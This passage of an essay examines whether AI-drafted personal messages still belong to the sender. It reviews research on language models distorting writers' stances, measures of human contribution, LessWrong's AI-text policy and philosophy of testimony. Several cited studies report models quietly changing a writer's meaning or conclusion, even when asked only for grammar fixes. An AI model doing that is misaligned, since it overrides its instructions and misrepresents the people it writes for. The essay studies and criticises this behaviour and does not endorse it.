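Ben might expect to be safe if he asks only for corrections. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this with essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave three models the original essays and the comments, with instructions ranging from making a general revision to fixing the grammar without changing the content.

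They compared the revisions by using software to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, and the shift was still considerable when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

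Embeddings also pick up some differences in style, so distance alone doesn't prove that the meaning changed. Individual edits are better evidence. One student concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason so that it no longer supports the conclusion. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, the models frequently changed a student's conclusion even under these narrow instructions.

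The three models were small and inexpensive, and a stronger model might follow its instructions better. Length also matters, because Ben could compare a corrected three-sentence note with his own draft word by word, but few people would do that with an essay.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found a related problem with a larger group of models. They asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored how strongly each post supported or opposed its topic. The models tended to push posts in consistent directions, for example toward feminism and against atheism. The main analysis counted only posts that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, because a user would probably notice a reversal. Most of the models were freely downloadable,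 some of them small, but the nine also included OpenAI's more recent gpt-5.6-luna.

### Why people approve what they wouldn't have written

Tsirtsis and colleagues begin with an imaginary user who drafts a post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education. The model returns a call to "embrace the potential of AI" and "revolutionize education for every student". The user finds this more engaging and posts it. The new version doesn't contradict the draft, so a reader checking for contradictions would accept it, but it drops the uncertainty the user expressed with "might".

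This kind of checking seems to be common. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written a short piece about social media's effect on society. A model had suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The participants watched a replay of their writing and explained what they had been thinking. When a suggestion appeared, many had stopped working out what to say and considered whether they agreed with it instead. One participant accepted suggestions because "they just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong!"

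The participants felt in control because they could always reject a suggestion or change it later. But when Bhat and colleagues analyzed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, they found that the topics a person saw in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the finished piece, even after accounting for suggested text the person had accepted directly. The researchers had deliberately given the model an opinion, and the model was an old one based on GPT-3, so the study is better evidence of how the influence works than of how strong it is with an ordinary assistant today.

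The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), gives two reasons why "nodding along" to a text differs from producing it. It's easy to accept a word that is already on the page, even if it is only roughly right. People also don't know everything that guides their own choice of words, so they can't easily tell what they have lost when a model chooses for them. In Ben's rewritten note, Ana's father was "too proud to ask for directions". Ben might well read that, remember the drive and approve it, although he would never have thought to call the man proud.

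Sometimes the sender approves a draft more enthusiastically. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine reading a model's paragraph and thinking, "That's what we were trying to say." They may be right, but they see a risk of self-deception, because after reading the paragraph they can no longer tell what they would have written without it.

The draft can also change what the writer believes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received suggestions from a model that the researchers had biased toward one side. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports that such suggestions shifted the writers' own attitudes.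 This complicates the adoption view, because someone whose opinion has moved toward the draft can sincerely stand by it, yet it would be odd to say that the draft expressed what they had wanted to say.

### Did the AI version say it better?

In the main study, 52% of those who preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, gave as a reason that it was closer to their opinion than what they had written themselves. They may have been right, because the researchers measured distortion against a person's own paragraph, which can also misrepresent its writer. People who find writing difficult may sound less sure or less informed than they are, so some of the distortion in their case could be a correction. The shifts were also larger where a person's own paragraph had made a weaker impression. A commenter on the Daily Nous article similarly observed that the better models seem good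 at identifying what people wanted to say but didn't quite manage to.

In an additional analysis, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were in their opinion. AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate, whereas it should have made them more accurate if the models had mostly been correcting for clumsy writing. Self-reports aren't perfect, but writers are probably the best judges of how confident they are.

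The writers and the readers could both be right, because they judged different things. A writer who says that a paragraph reflects their opinion may mean that it takes their side and gives good reasons. Readers also form an impression of the writer, including how strongly the writer holds the opinion. A model could therefore argue a writer's case better than the writer did, yet make the writer sound more certain than they were.

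The writers were much more willing to let AI make them seem clearer than to let it make them seem more politically extreme. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance ratings were 81 and 35. The same paragraph had both effects, and the writers usually approved it.

People can also take responsibility for a text without feeling that it is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), users didn't feel they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users of the model said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed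 from the others to begin with.

In that experiment, heavy users were more likely to end up neutral on the question, whereas the paragraphs in the UK study made people seem more extreme. The most likely explanation is that the UK writers' input always gave the model a position, while someone who just asks for an essay about money and happiness may not say what they think. In both cases, the text did not show how strongly the person held their view, and the person was content to use it.

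### Warnings, instructions and a filter

Writers may approve unwelcome changes because they don't know about them. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One warning said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. A more specific warning might do better, since a general one doesn't point to the sentence that needs changing.

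The researchers next tried to change the drafts themselves, with 769 new writers and a model that received only bullet points. They added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance. The distortion fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A filter worked better. The researchers trained one model to predict how readers would rate the stance of an AI paragraph, and another to predict, from the bullet points alone, how they would rate the paragraph that the writer would have written. The writing assistant then produced several drafts, and the filter chose the one with the lowest penalty:

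d = |predicted stance of the draft − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph − 50|

penalty = 0.688 × |d| if the draft is more extreme (d is above 0), and 0.448 × |d| otherwise

Stance runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and d is how much further the draft is from neutral than the writer's own paragraph would have been. The penalty is higher when a draft is more extreme than when it is more moderate, because more writers had objected to being made more extreme. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70. A draft that scores 85 is 15 points more extreme and has a penalty of 10.3. A draft that scores 62 is 8 points more moderate and has a penalty of 3.6, so the filter picks the draft that scores 62.

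This method, called reranking, cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59% without reranking. Readers who see an opinion as extreme also tend to see the writer as confident and clear, and choosing less extreme drafts removed about a quarter of the gain in both perceived confidence and clarity. The researchers concluded that developers will have little incentive to build assistants that distort less unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

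### Trust and persuasion

The distortions also affected what readers did. Röttger and colleagues gave each of 802 new readers 20 pence per paragraph and let them give any part of it to the paragraph's author. Readers were told that the author would receive triple what they gave and could return some of it, so giving more showed more trust. Readers gave an average of 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted writers. The difference was 0.58 pence where AI had changed readers' impressions least and 2.49 pence where it had changed them most.

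Another 7,996 readers rated their own views before and after reading a paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the writer's position than the unaided ones. Again the advantage was largest, at 2.87 points, where distortion was high, and was not detectable where it was low. The researchers took this as evidence that the distortion produces these effects, rather than AI assistance as such. But distortion was usually greater for people whose own paragraphs were weaker, so part of the advantage may reflect how unpersuasive those paragraphs were.

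That distinction may not matter much to the person deciding whom to trust. A reader who pays more because the author seems knowledgeable and confident is relying on an impression that the author's own paragraph wouldn't have given.

### Political opinions and condolences

All of these writers were paid participants in the UK who gave political opinions to strangers. They had little reason to worry about small changes in tone, and someone writing to a grieving friend might read a draft much more carefully. The models they used, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, are also out of date. Newer ones may distort less, or differently, although the results for gpt-5.6-luna suggest that the problem remains.

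In another respect, the study made checking easier than usual, because the writers had already put their opinion into their own words before they saw the AI version and could compare the two. If Ben types one line and waits for a draft, he has only a vague idea of what he might have said, and a fluent draft could easily replace it.

Unlike the readers in the study, Ana knows the writer, so a polished note won't convince her that Ben is better educated than he is. But she doesn't know how he took the news about her father, and she will look for that in the note. If he approves "heartbroken", he has told her that he is heartbroken and can't blame the model for it. She would read the word the same way whether he chose it because it was exactly right or left it in because it wasn't wrong.

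## How much of the content has to come from the sender?

People approve drafts containing much that they would never have said. A stricter rule would require some of the message to come from the sender. Many people set that requirement very low. TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* reports a survey of 7,200 adults in which 69% said that people can present AI-generated material as their own if they provided the prompt and approved the final version. Ben's one line would be enough by that standard. The survey came from Use.AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in that answer.

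Anyone who wants to ask more of senders than this needs a way to measure what they contributed.

### Words, ideas, time, control and answers

The simplest measure is the share of the words that the sender wrote, but it fails for translation. If Ben wrote his note to Ana in Portuguese and software translated it, all of the content would still be his even though he wrote none of the words she read.

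Ideas seem to matter more than words, but they don't have to originate with the sender. If the model suggests offering Ana a lift to the funeral, and Ben, who hadn't thought of that, makes the offer and turns up with the car, the offer is as much his as if his sister had suggested it. Still, writers do seem to care where the ideas in their own work come from. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people felt less ownership of a text when AI had helped to generate the ideas. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) asked writers to rate AI's contribution to the core ideas, the structure and the wording separately, but then averaged the ratings, which gave wording the same weight as ideas.

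The sender's time is easier to measure than the sender's share of the content. The essayist Gwern Branwen proposes in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Similarly, Alpert (2026), in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, says engineers at the company Clay should spend more time on a document than its readers do. This makes sense for a long document with many readers. But Ana can read Ben's note in fifteen seconds, and he could spend longer than that without contributing anything. He could also spend forty minutes getting a model to express regret he doesn't feel about missing a funeral he chose to skip.

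Control is the power to change the result. Ben has complete control over any draft he reads before sending. The writers in the UK study of political opinions had the same control but seldom used it, so having control doesn't show how much a sender contributed. Counting only the control people use doesn't work either, because a writer whose first draft happened to come out right would then have contributed nothing.

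Who writes first may matter more than how much of the content comes from the sender. *PeerPen* (2026) tested an AI tool for people who answer others' posts about mental health. Participants could change whatever they liked, whether they or the tool wrote first. Those who wrote a reply and then revised it with the tool called this a collaboration, and one described it as "about a 50-50 effort". When the tool supplied the text and they edited it, several felt like proofreaders rather than authors.

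These feelings are an unreliable measure of contribution, though. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. Their sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a 7-point scale for the texts written with AI, although some of that difference could be due to the different tasks. Tailoring the suggestions to a sample of the person's earlier writing restored about 0.43 points, even though these people took more of their text from the AI.

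Another of Alpert's rules is that a writer must be able to answer the question "What did you mean by this line?" without blaming the AI. This is probably the best of the five measures, because it tests what the sender has in mind rather than how the text was produced. It still gets some cases wrong. If an agent finds the drive to the coast in Ben's mailbox and writes to Ana about it, Ben could talk about that drive at length, although he never knew about the message. And someone who writes "I love you" may mean it completely but have no idea how to answer "Why?"

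The measures often disagree about the same message.

| How Ben's message came about | His words | His ideas | His time | His control | Can he answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He types "so sorry, thinking of you" in a checkout line | All | All | Seconds | Full | Yes |
| He has his own draft rewritten and reads the result | Some | Nearly all | Minutes | Full | Yes, except perhaps for "too proud" |
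| He types one line, then reads and sends the result | Almost none | Almost none | A minute | Full | Not for the illness or the welcome |
| He rejects drafts for an hour until one is right | Few | Some | An hour | Full | Yes |
| His agent finds the drive in his mailbox | Few or none | The memory | None | None | Yes, for the drive |

### A percentage for human contribution

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single number for the human contribution, based on information theory. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3. A text carries more bits the less likely a model was to produce it.

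If x is what the person gave the model and y is the resulting text, the human contribution is

φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

I(y) is the information in the text when the model has no prompt, and I(y | x) is the information that remains once the model has the prompt. If a note contains 200 bits without the prompt and 150 with it, the prompt accounts for 50 bits, so the human contribution is 25%.

Xie and colleagues tested the formula on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. Scores were highest when the model had polished a complete human text, lower when it had worked from a summary, and lower still when it had only a title. For the same title, longer outputs scored lower. The researchers also showed people 1,000 pairs of texts whose scores clearly differed and asked which text in each pair had more human contribution. The answers matched the formula for 97.4% of the pairs.

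They then scored real requests to ChatGPT. One user pasted in the opening of a story and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in the second person, which scored 92.9%. Another asked for a 50-word description of a half-elephant, half-mouse animal, which scored 16.1%.

But the formula counts anything the user pasted in, even if someone else wrote it. If Ben found a stranger's condolence letter online and asked a model to change the names, he would probably score very high. Xie and colleagues also caution that the formula leaves out what people contribute by selecting and editing. And it measures how much of the text depends on the prompt, while Ana wants to know how much she can learn about Ben from the text.

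### "Just send me the prompt"

Many people who receive AI-written messages say they would rather have received the prompt. In August 2026 the statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *To the three different people who sent me chatbot emails today*, "Just send me your goddamn prompt." A post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, collects other examples. In that post, *just posting some prompts*, the writer Jacob Falkovich argues that anyone who has told a model exactly what they want to say, to whom and why, might as well publish those instructions. Byrne Hobart wants the prompt so that ChatGPT can tailor the essay to his own interests.

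A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, supports them. Let S be Ben's state, meaning what he knows, remembers, feels and intends. He types a prompt P, and the model turns it into a message M. The mutual information I(S;P) is how many bits a reader learns about Ben from the prompt, on average, and I(S;M) is how many they learn from the message. The inequality is

I(S;M) ≤ I(S;P)

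so the message can't tell Ana more about Ben than the prompt would have.

The proof is short. Someone who reads both the prompt and the message learns the same total in either order:

I(S;P) + I(S;M | P) = I(S;M) + I(S;P | M)

Here I(S;M | P) is what the message adds for someone who has already read the prompt. The model has no information about Ben except the prompt, and everything else in the message comes from its training and from chance, so this term is zero. That leaves

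I(S;M) = I(S;P) − I(S;P | M)

The last term is the information the prompt would add for someone who has already read the message. It can't be negative, so by this measure the message is never more informative than the prompt. In Ben's case the term is greater than zero, because Ana would also learn from the prompt that he had asked a model to write to her.

To get rough numbers, suppose Ana had guessed in advance how likely each item in Ben's own draft was. The chances below are invented, and each assumes she already knows the rows above it.

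| What Ana learns about Ben | Chance she would have given it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| He has heard the news and decided to write | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| The memory on his mind is the drive to the coast | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| What stayed with him is that her father got lost and wouldn't ask | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| He plans to call her, on Sunday | 1 in 8 | 3 |

Ben's own draft is 26 words long and tells Ana about 13.6 bits about him. The note that the model wrote from one line is 49 words long and tells her about 1 bit, since only the first row was in the prompt. (The inequality concerns averages over everything Ben might have sent, while these figures are for two particular messages, but they give an idea of the scale.)

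Ana will think she has learned much more than 1 bit from the note, because it mentions a welcome, a broken heart and an illness. The inequality applies to a reader who knows how the message came about, so others can still draw false conclusions.

Ben can also contribute by choosing among drafts. If the model offers k drafts, his choice adds at most log2 k bits on average, so eight drafts allow up to 3 bits. To make up the 12.6 bits missing from the note, he would need about 6,400 drafts, and one of them would have to mention the drive by luck, so it would be quicker to type two sentences himself.

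### Edits, old emails and wedding vows

The argument assumes that Ben contributes to the message only through the prompt, but he can also edit the draft. If he adds a sentence about the coast, Ana can learn more from the message than from his one-line prompt. His later instructions count too, and after those it may be hard to say what "the prompt" was. In *just posting some prompts*, a LessWrong user wanted to publish the prompts behind a set of research reports, but could recover only a few. The others were longer specifications that Claude had produced from the originals. LessWrong's software automatically rejected the post under a rule against AI-generated or AI-edited work.

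The assumption also fails when the model has read Ben's mail. His prompt might be "write to Ana about her dad, look at my old emails", while the message describes the drive to the coast. Ana would learn more from the message than from the prompt, but she would be learning about Ben as he was when he wrote those emails, perhaps ten years ago. People seem to give senders some credit for such material. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 people that the researchers repeated in four countries, participants generally gave users more credit for a good result when the model had been trained further on the user's own earlier writing. They didn't blame those users significantly more or less for a harmful result.

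The inequality also applies only to what Ana learns about Ben. If she asks him how to register a death and he sends her a model's answer, she could learn much from it that wasn't in his prompt, although she could have asked a model herself.

The number of bits also doesn't show how easily Ana can use them. A note in Portuguese contains at least as much information about Ben as its translation does, but it doesn't help her if she can't read Portuguese. *What if I, literally, just show you the prompt?* decides against publishing prompts instead of essays because text addressed to readers is easier for them to follow. It adds that the work of writing a prompt often makes the model unnecessary.

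The biggest omission is that people don't send messages only to inform. "I'm so sorry" isn't in the table because Ana would have expected it from any friend, so it carries almost no information. She might still be hurt if Ben left it out. Couples at a wedding often repeat vows that somebody else wrote and that the guests already know. The vows carry close to zero bits, but the couple are still bound by them. Counting bits doesn't measure whether a person has taken responsibility for a sentence.

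This also explains why the slogan is better advice for work than for condolences. If Ben had sent Ana his prompt, "write a nice message to my friend Ana, her dad died", she would have learned no less about him, but the message would have been awful to receive.

### How readers divide the credit

Ordinary people's judgments of authorship depend on how much help the writer had. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 people to consider someone who had help with a short novel. The scenario had six versions, which varied the amount of help (high, medium or low) and whether it came from a person or an AI.

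The amount of help affected how much participants saw the writer as the novel's author and creator, and how responsible they held the writer for it. Whether the helper was a person or an AI made no difference to these judgments. But participants gave a human assistant more authorship, creatorship and responsibility than an AI that had done the same work. So when the helper is an AI, some of the authorship seems to go to nobody, since the AI gets less than a person would and the writer gets no more than with a human helper.

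Participants also thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help. That makes sense if disclosure is meant to credit helpers, but Ana would want to know about the model for a different reason.

According to *Opinion paper: generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, the respondents all had at least a bachelor's degree, and Formosa and colleagues concluded that authorship and disclosure should be matters of degree. A graded approach works for a survey, where participants can read exactly how much help the writer had, but people who run a forum usually see only the text when they decide whether a post is acceptable.

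### LessWrong's attempt to draw a line

In March 2025, LessWrong told established users who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words, so Ben would have had to spend about a minute on his 49-word note. They also had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the result, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text.

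Commenters quickly found difficult cases. One pointed out that somebody could request an essay with a vague prompt, proofread it and still comply with the policy. The reply was that such an essay would almost certainly fail on style. Another user, who estimated that Claude now accounted for 40 to 50% of their thinking, didn't know how to apply the policy. This user linked to two comments from the same discussion, one written with Claude's help, which had 13 upvotes, and one written alone, which had 1.

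A year later the moderators admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban. They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else. In March 2026, LessWrong replaced the rule about minutes with one about how the text was produced.

| Counts as model output | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote | Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
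| Text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited | Text that a person wrote, using facts or arguments found with a model's help |
| Text that a model wrote and a person edited | Computer code |

Authors had to put model output in a block labeled with the model's name. The site would automatically reject posts whose remaining text scored too high on an AI detector. In a footnote, the site explained "substantially" with the words "We'll know it when we see it."

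The new rule is stricter than the adoption view because, under it, even careful editing doesn't make a model's text a person's own. It still allows ideas to come from a model, as long as the wording doesn't. The moderators drew on an essay called *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. They worried about authors who are asked by a reader why they are so confident of a claim, reread it, and realize that they aren't confident.

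Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rule would cover much of his work. He often dictates a full rough draft, gives Gemini the recording with samples of his past writing and instructions to preserve his voice, and edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have to label several popular posts as model output, and he expected readers to take the label as a reason to skip them. Another user was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictating them in much the same way and having Claude clean them up.

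By most of the measures above, these posts belong to the people who dictated them. The ideas are theirs, they spent the time, and they can answer questions. The information argument also supports this, because the prompt is a recording of everything they wanted to say. Only the wording is partly the model's, and how much depends on what "clean up" means. One commenter asked whether it meant removing the "um"s or something more extensive, and Nanda's list of what he needed help with included clumsy wording and changes of mind.

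Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, replied that he hadn't had transcription in mind and that light editing afterward was fine. He drew the line somewhere between changing a few sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. He also said that none of Nanda's posts had struck him as AI writing, and according to another reply, the detector wouldn't have flagged them. The moderators were therefore partly judging how a text read, although the written rule is about how it was produced.

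Nanda suggested two alternatives. The first was a tag showing, on a scale, how much a model had contributed. A reply objected that labeling a post as half AI would help little, since readers still couldn't tell whether a phrase such as "I was surprised by X" described anything that had happened to the author. His second suggestion was to let authors declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator said this was roughly the standard the moderators had in mind, but that people, including many with a long record on the site, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. The UK writers who approved paragraphs that made them sound more extreme had the same trouble.

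The moderators believed in one standard but couldn't leave authors to apply it, so they enforced a cruder one. They did offer to check a heavily edited post before publication if the author asked. A forum with a few moderators can do this, but nobody can do it for Ana's mail.

### A forum post, a work email and a love letter

A single threshold for how much the sender must contribute would have to suit messages that people read for very different reasons. Readers of a forum post mostly want an argument that its author can defend, so it matters little whether a model suggested the argument if the author understands it. Colleagues reading an email that says a meeting has moved to three o'clock need the time to be right, so software could write every word.

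Even one office needs different standards for different kinds of writing. Alpert calls technical plans and reviews of past failures "proof of thought" because engineers are supposed to learn by writing them. An accurate review written by a model could still defeat that purpose. But Alpert lets engineers quote a model's text word for word if they mark it, for instance when asking colleagues whether an idea is worth pursuing.

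A love letter is about the writer's state of mind. If someone wrote 95% of the letter and let a model add a tender memory of an evening that never happened, that memory would probably spoil it. Few people would complain if someone copied out a poem by hand because it described exactly what they felt, even though they had written none of the words.

For personal messages, it therefore seems better to look at what each sentence is about than to set a percentage. A sentence about the sender's own mind needs a basis there, such as a memory, a feeling they recognize or a plan they have made. A fact about the world can come from anywhere as long as the sender checks it, and a greeting such as "Dear Ana" can come from anywhere too. The sender would have to contribute far more to a love letter than to a message moving a meeting. Ben would have to find out whether there had been an illness. If he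 had never been to Ana's home, he would have to delete the sentence about her father's welcome, even if he had written every other word himself.

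## Can the recipient take the sender's word for what the message says?

Suppose Ana asks Ben how soon she has to register her father's death, and he writes back that she has five days. She puts the date in her calendar and doesn't look up the rule. Ben's reply is testimony, because he told her the deadline so that she may believe it on his word. But if he pasted her question into a model and sent her the answer, it isn't obvious whose word she has taken, if anyone's.

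### Ben's word and the model's accuracy

Philosophers disagree about what justifies people in believing what others tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, one of the main questions is whether a speaker's say-so justifies a belief as evidence or as something else, such as an assurance.

Richard Moran favors the assurance view, which Nickel sums up as the position that people can gain knowledge from others because telling someone something assures them of it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. Ana might believe Ben's statement about the deadline because his messages about paperwork have always been right, much as she would trust a good thermometer. If she believes Ben, her reason is that he has openly taken responsibility for the statement's truth.

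*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If someone needs to know the time and you tell them it's noon, they slight you by giving your answer no weight, unless they doubt your watch because they saw you bang it against a lamppost. Someone who merely overhears your answer can ignore it without slighting you. On Hinchman's definition, Ben tells Ana something if he asserts it intending her to gain a right to believe it by recognizing this intention, and she does recognize it. Grice's speaker has a similar nested intention but tries to produce a belief in the hearer, while Hinchman's tries only to entitle the hearer to one.

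Ana may then hold Ben to account. If someone challenges her about the five days, she can ask him for a reason, and if the deadline was really three days, she can complain to him. Moran and Benjamin McMyler take this right to complain as a sign that testimony depends on assurance rather than evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* cite critics' replies.

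One of those critics, Jennifer Lackey, thinks what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable, even if the speaker doesn't believe them. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* retells her example of Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella believes the creation story in Genesis but teaches the scientific account of how species arose, because she wants to keep her religion out of the classroom. Her pupils still seem to learn the scientific account from her.

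Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, finds the example compelling but doubts that what speakers say matters more than what they believe. If the pupils found out why Stella rejects her own lessons, some of them might reject the lessons too, which suggests that they had been relying on an assumption about what she believed.

A model can also produce true sentences without believing them, so the two views give different verdicts on Ben's message.

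| How the deadline got into the message | Assurance view: has Ben given Ana his word? | Reliability view: can Ana learn the deadline from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben looked it up and wrote it himself | Yes | Yes, if he is careful about such things |
| Ben guessed | Yes, but he can't back it up | No, even if he guessed right |
| A model wrote it, and Ben read and sent it without checking | Yes, but he can hardly back it up | Yes, if the model is reliable about such rules |
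| A model wrote it, and Ben sent it unread | No, because he didn't intend to tell her about a deadline | Yes, if the model is reliable about such rules |

Lackey also thinks that hearers need at least some positive reasons to believe a speaker. Ana has plenty, but they are all about Ben. She reasons that his answer is probably true because he is usually right about this sort of thing. If a model wrote the answer, she is relying on the track record of the wrong source. She may then form a true belief from a reliable source, but for a bad reason.

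Hinchman's watch example is relevant here too. If Ana knows that the answer came from a model, she can doubt the model without slighting Ben, but otherwise she can only doubt him.

### The argument that model text is not testimony

LessWrong's moderators based part of their policy on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by a user called TsviBT. The argument runs roughly as follows:

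1. Readers care about the thinking that produced a text, so two identical texts can deserve different responses.
2. People can't easily check most of what others tell them. They need speakers to stake some reputation on each assertion, so that they can keep track of who tends to be right about what.
3. They also need to be able to question the speaker, who may have to explain a claim, give an example or name a source.
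4. Model text has no such thinking behind it, nobody with a reputation at stake, and nobody to question.
5. So people shouldn't share model text as though someone had written it.

The first step is the claim that text does not "screen off" thought. In probability, one fact screens off another if learning the second makes no difference once you know the first. In the comments, TsviBT compared the issue to the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. If the host knew where the car was and avoided it, switching to the last door wins two times in three. If the host picked a door at random and it happened to have a goat, switching wins only half the time. You see the same thing in both cases, but the odds depend on how the host chose the door.

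Ana is in a similar position when she reads "I'll always remember how welcome he made me feel in your home." Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben has such a memory, and that, writing alone, he would include this sentence 20% of the time if he had the memory and 1% of the time if he didn't. The sentence should then raise her confidence to about 95%, which is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01). But if a model produced the sentence from his one line and he sent it unread, it was equally likely to appear whether or not he had the memory, and her confidence should stay at 50%.

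For the third step, TsviBT imagines that Bob calls Alice a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, and David concludes that people should ostracize her. If Bob and Carol both got their information from Eve, David has only one source, not the two he assumed. He can find this out by asking them. Model text makes sources harder to trace because, according to TsviBT, it consists of "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses".

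TsviBT also answers senders who think a particular text is good enough to share. If it contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know enough to share it. If they have investigated, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to share it. This advice is reasonable for forum essays but doesn't suit Ana's question. The deadline wouldn't surprise a registrar, but Ana needs to know it, and Ben can't improve much on "five days".

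The fourth step is only partly true of a message with a name on it. Ben's reputation is at stake when he tells Ana that she has five days. TsviBT agrees that people can't escape blame for a false claim by saying afterward that it was only AI text. Ana can also question Ben, though he may not have an answer.

### Does it matter whether a model can assert anything?

Commenters immediately objected to the claim that no relevant thinking lies behind model text. One pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 would run code and correct itself when given a hard scientific task, which looks a lot like investigating. TsviBT accepted that models may have the mental states needed to handle grammar or to state that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but thought they lacked the deeper ones that generate new concepts.

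Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from a claim about respect. People who pass on knowledge by asserting something normally cooperate with their listeners. They are disposed to consider the listener's goal in the conversation and act accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint activity, we owe such respect to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to present-day language models, so they can't be showing it to us and therefore can't assert anything. People might still learn from these models as they do from a reliable clock.

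Almotahari also quotes an opposing argument about airport loudspeakers. If an employee asserts something by announcing it to passengers, why doesn't a computer assert it by making the same announcement over the same loudspeaker? Passengers can learn it equally well from either.

Ana doesn't need to settle this. TsviBT also offers a weaker premise, which would hold even if models had minds: their text "is not your testimony, regardless of whether or not it is 'testimony'." If Claude really does assert, with every consideration for Ana, that she has five days, then she has Claude's word for it when she thought she had Ben's.

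This weaker premise will hold up better as models improve, but it can't be true of every text a model writes. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models inherit "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It also discusses a philosopher who sees a chatbot's output as a prop in a game of make-believe, but who grants that the output becomes an email when a person appropriates it. Whether a sentence is Ben's testimony therefore depends on what he did with it.

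### Claims that need someone's word

Some claims don't need anyone to vouch for them. A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* imagined two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that is easy to verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, from interviews in nursing homes. If both posts turn out to be model output, the number is as valuable as before, but the accounts lose all their value, even if no reader could have told the difference.

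Ben's message to Ana could contain both kinds of claim. She can check the deadline with the registrar, but she can't check whether he remembers feeling welcome. Yet she asked him about the deadline so that she wouldn't have to look it up.

One of LessWrong's moderators thought that when a model writes the text, readers lose the author's implicit assurance that each statement is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. The moderator considered this a more important problem than false "I" statements. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point in the post that Daily Nous quoted. Readers don't have time to evaluate every argument, so it helps to know that an expert thought one was worth writing out, which he calls evidence about evidence.

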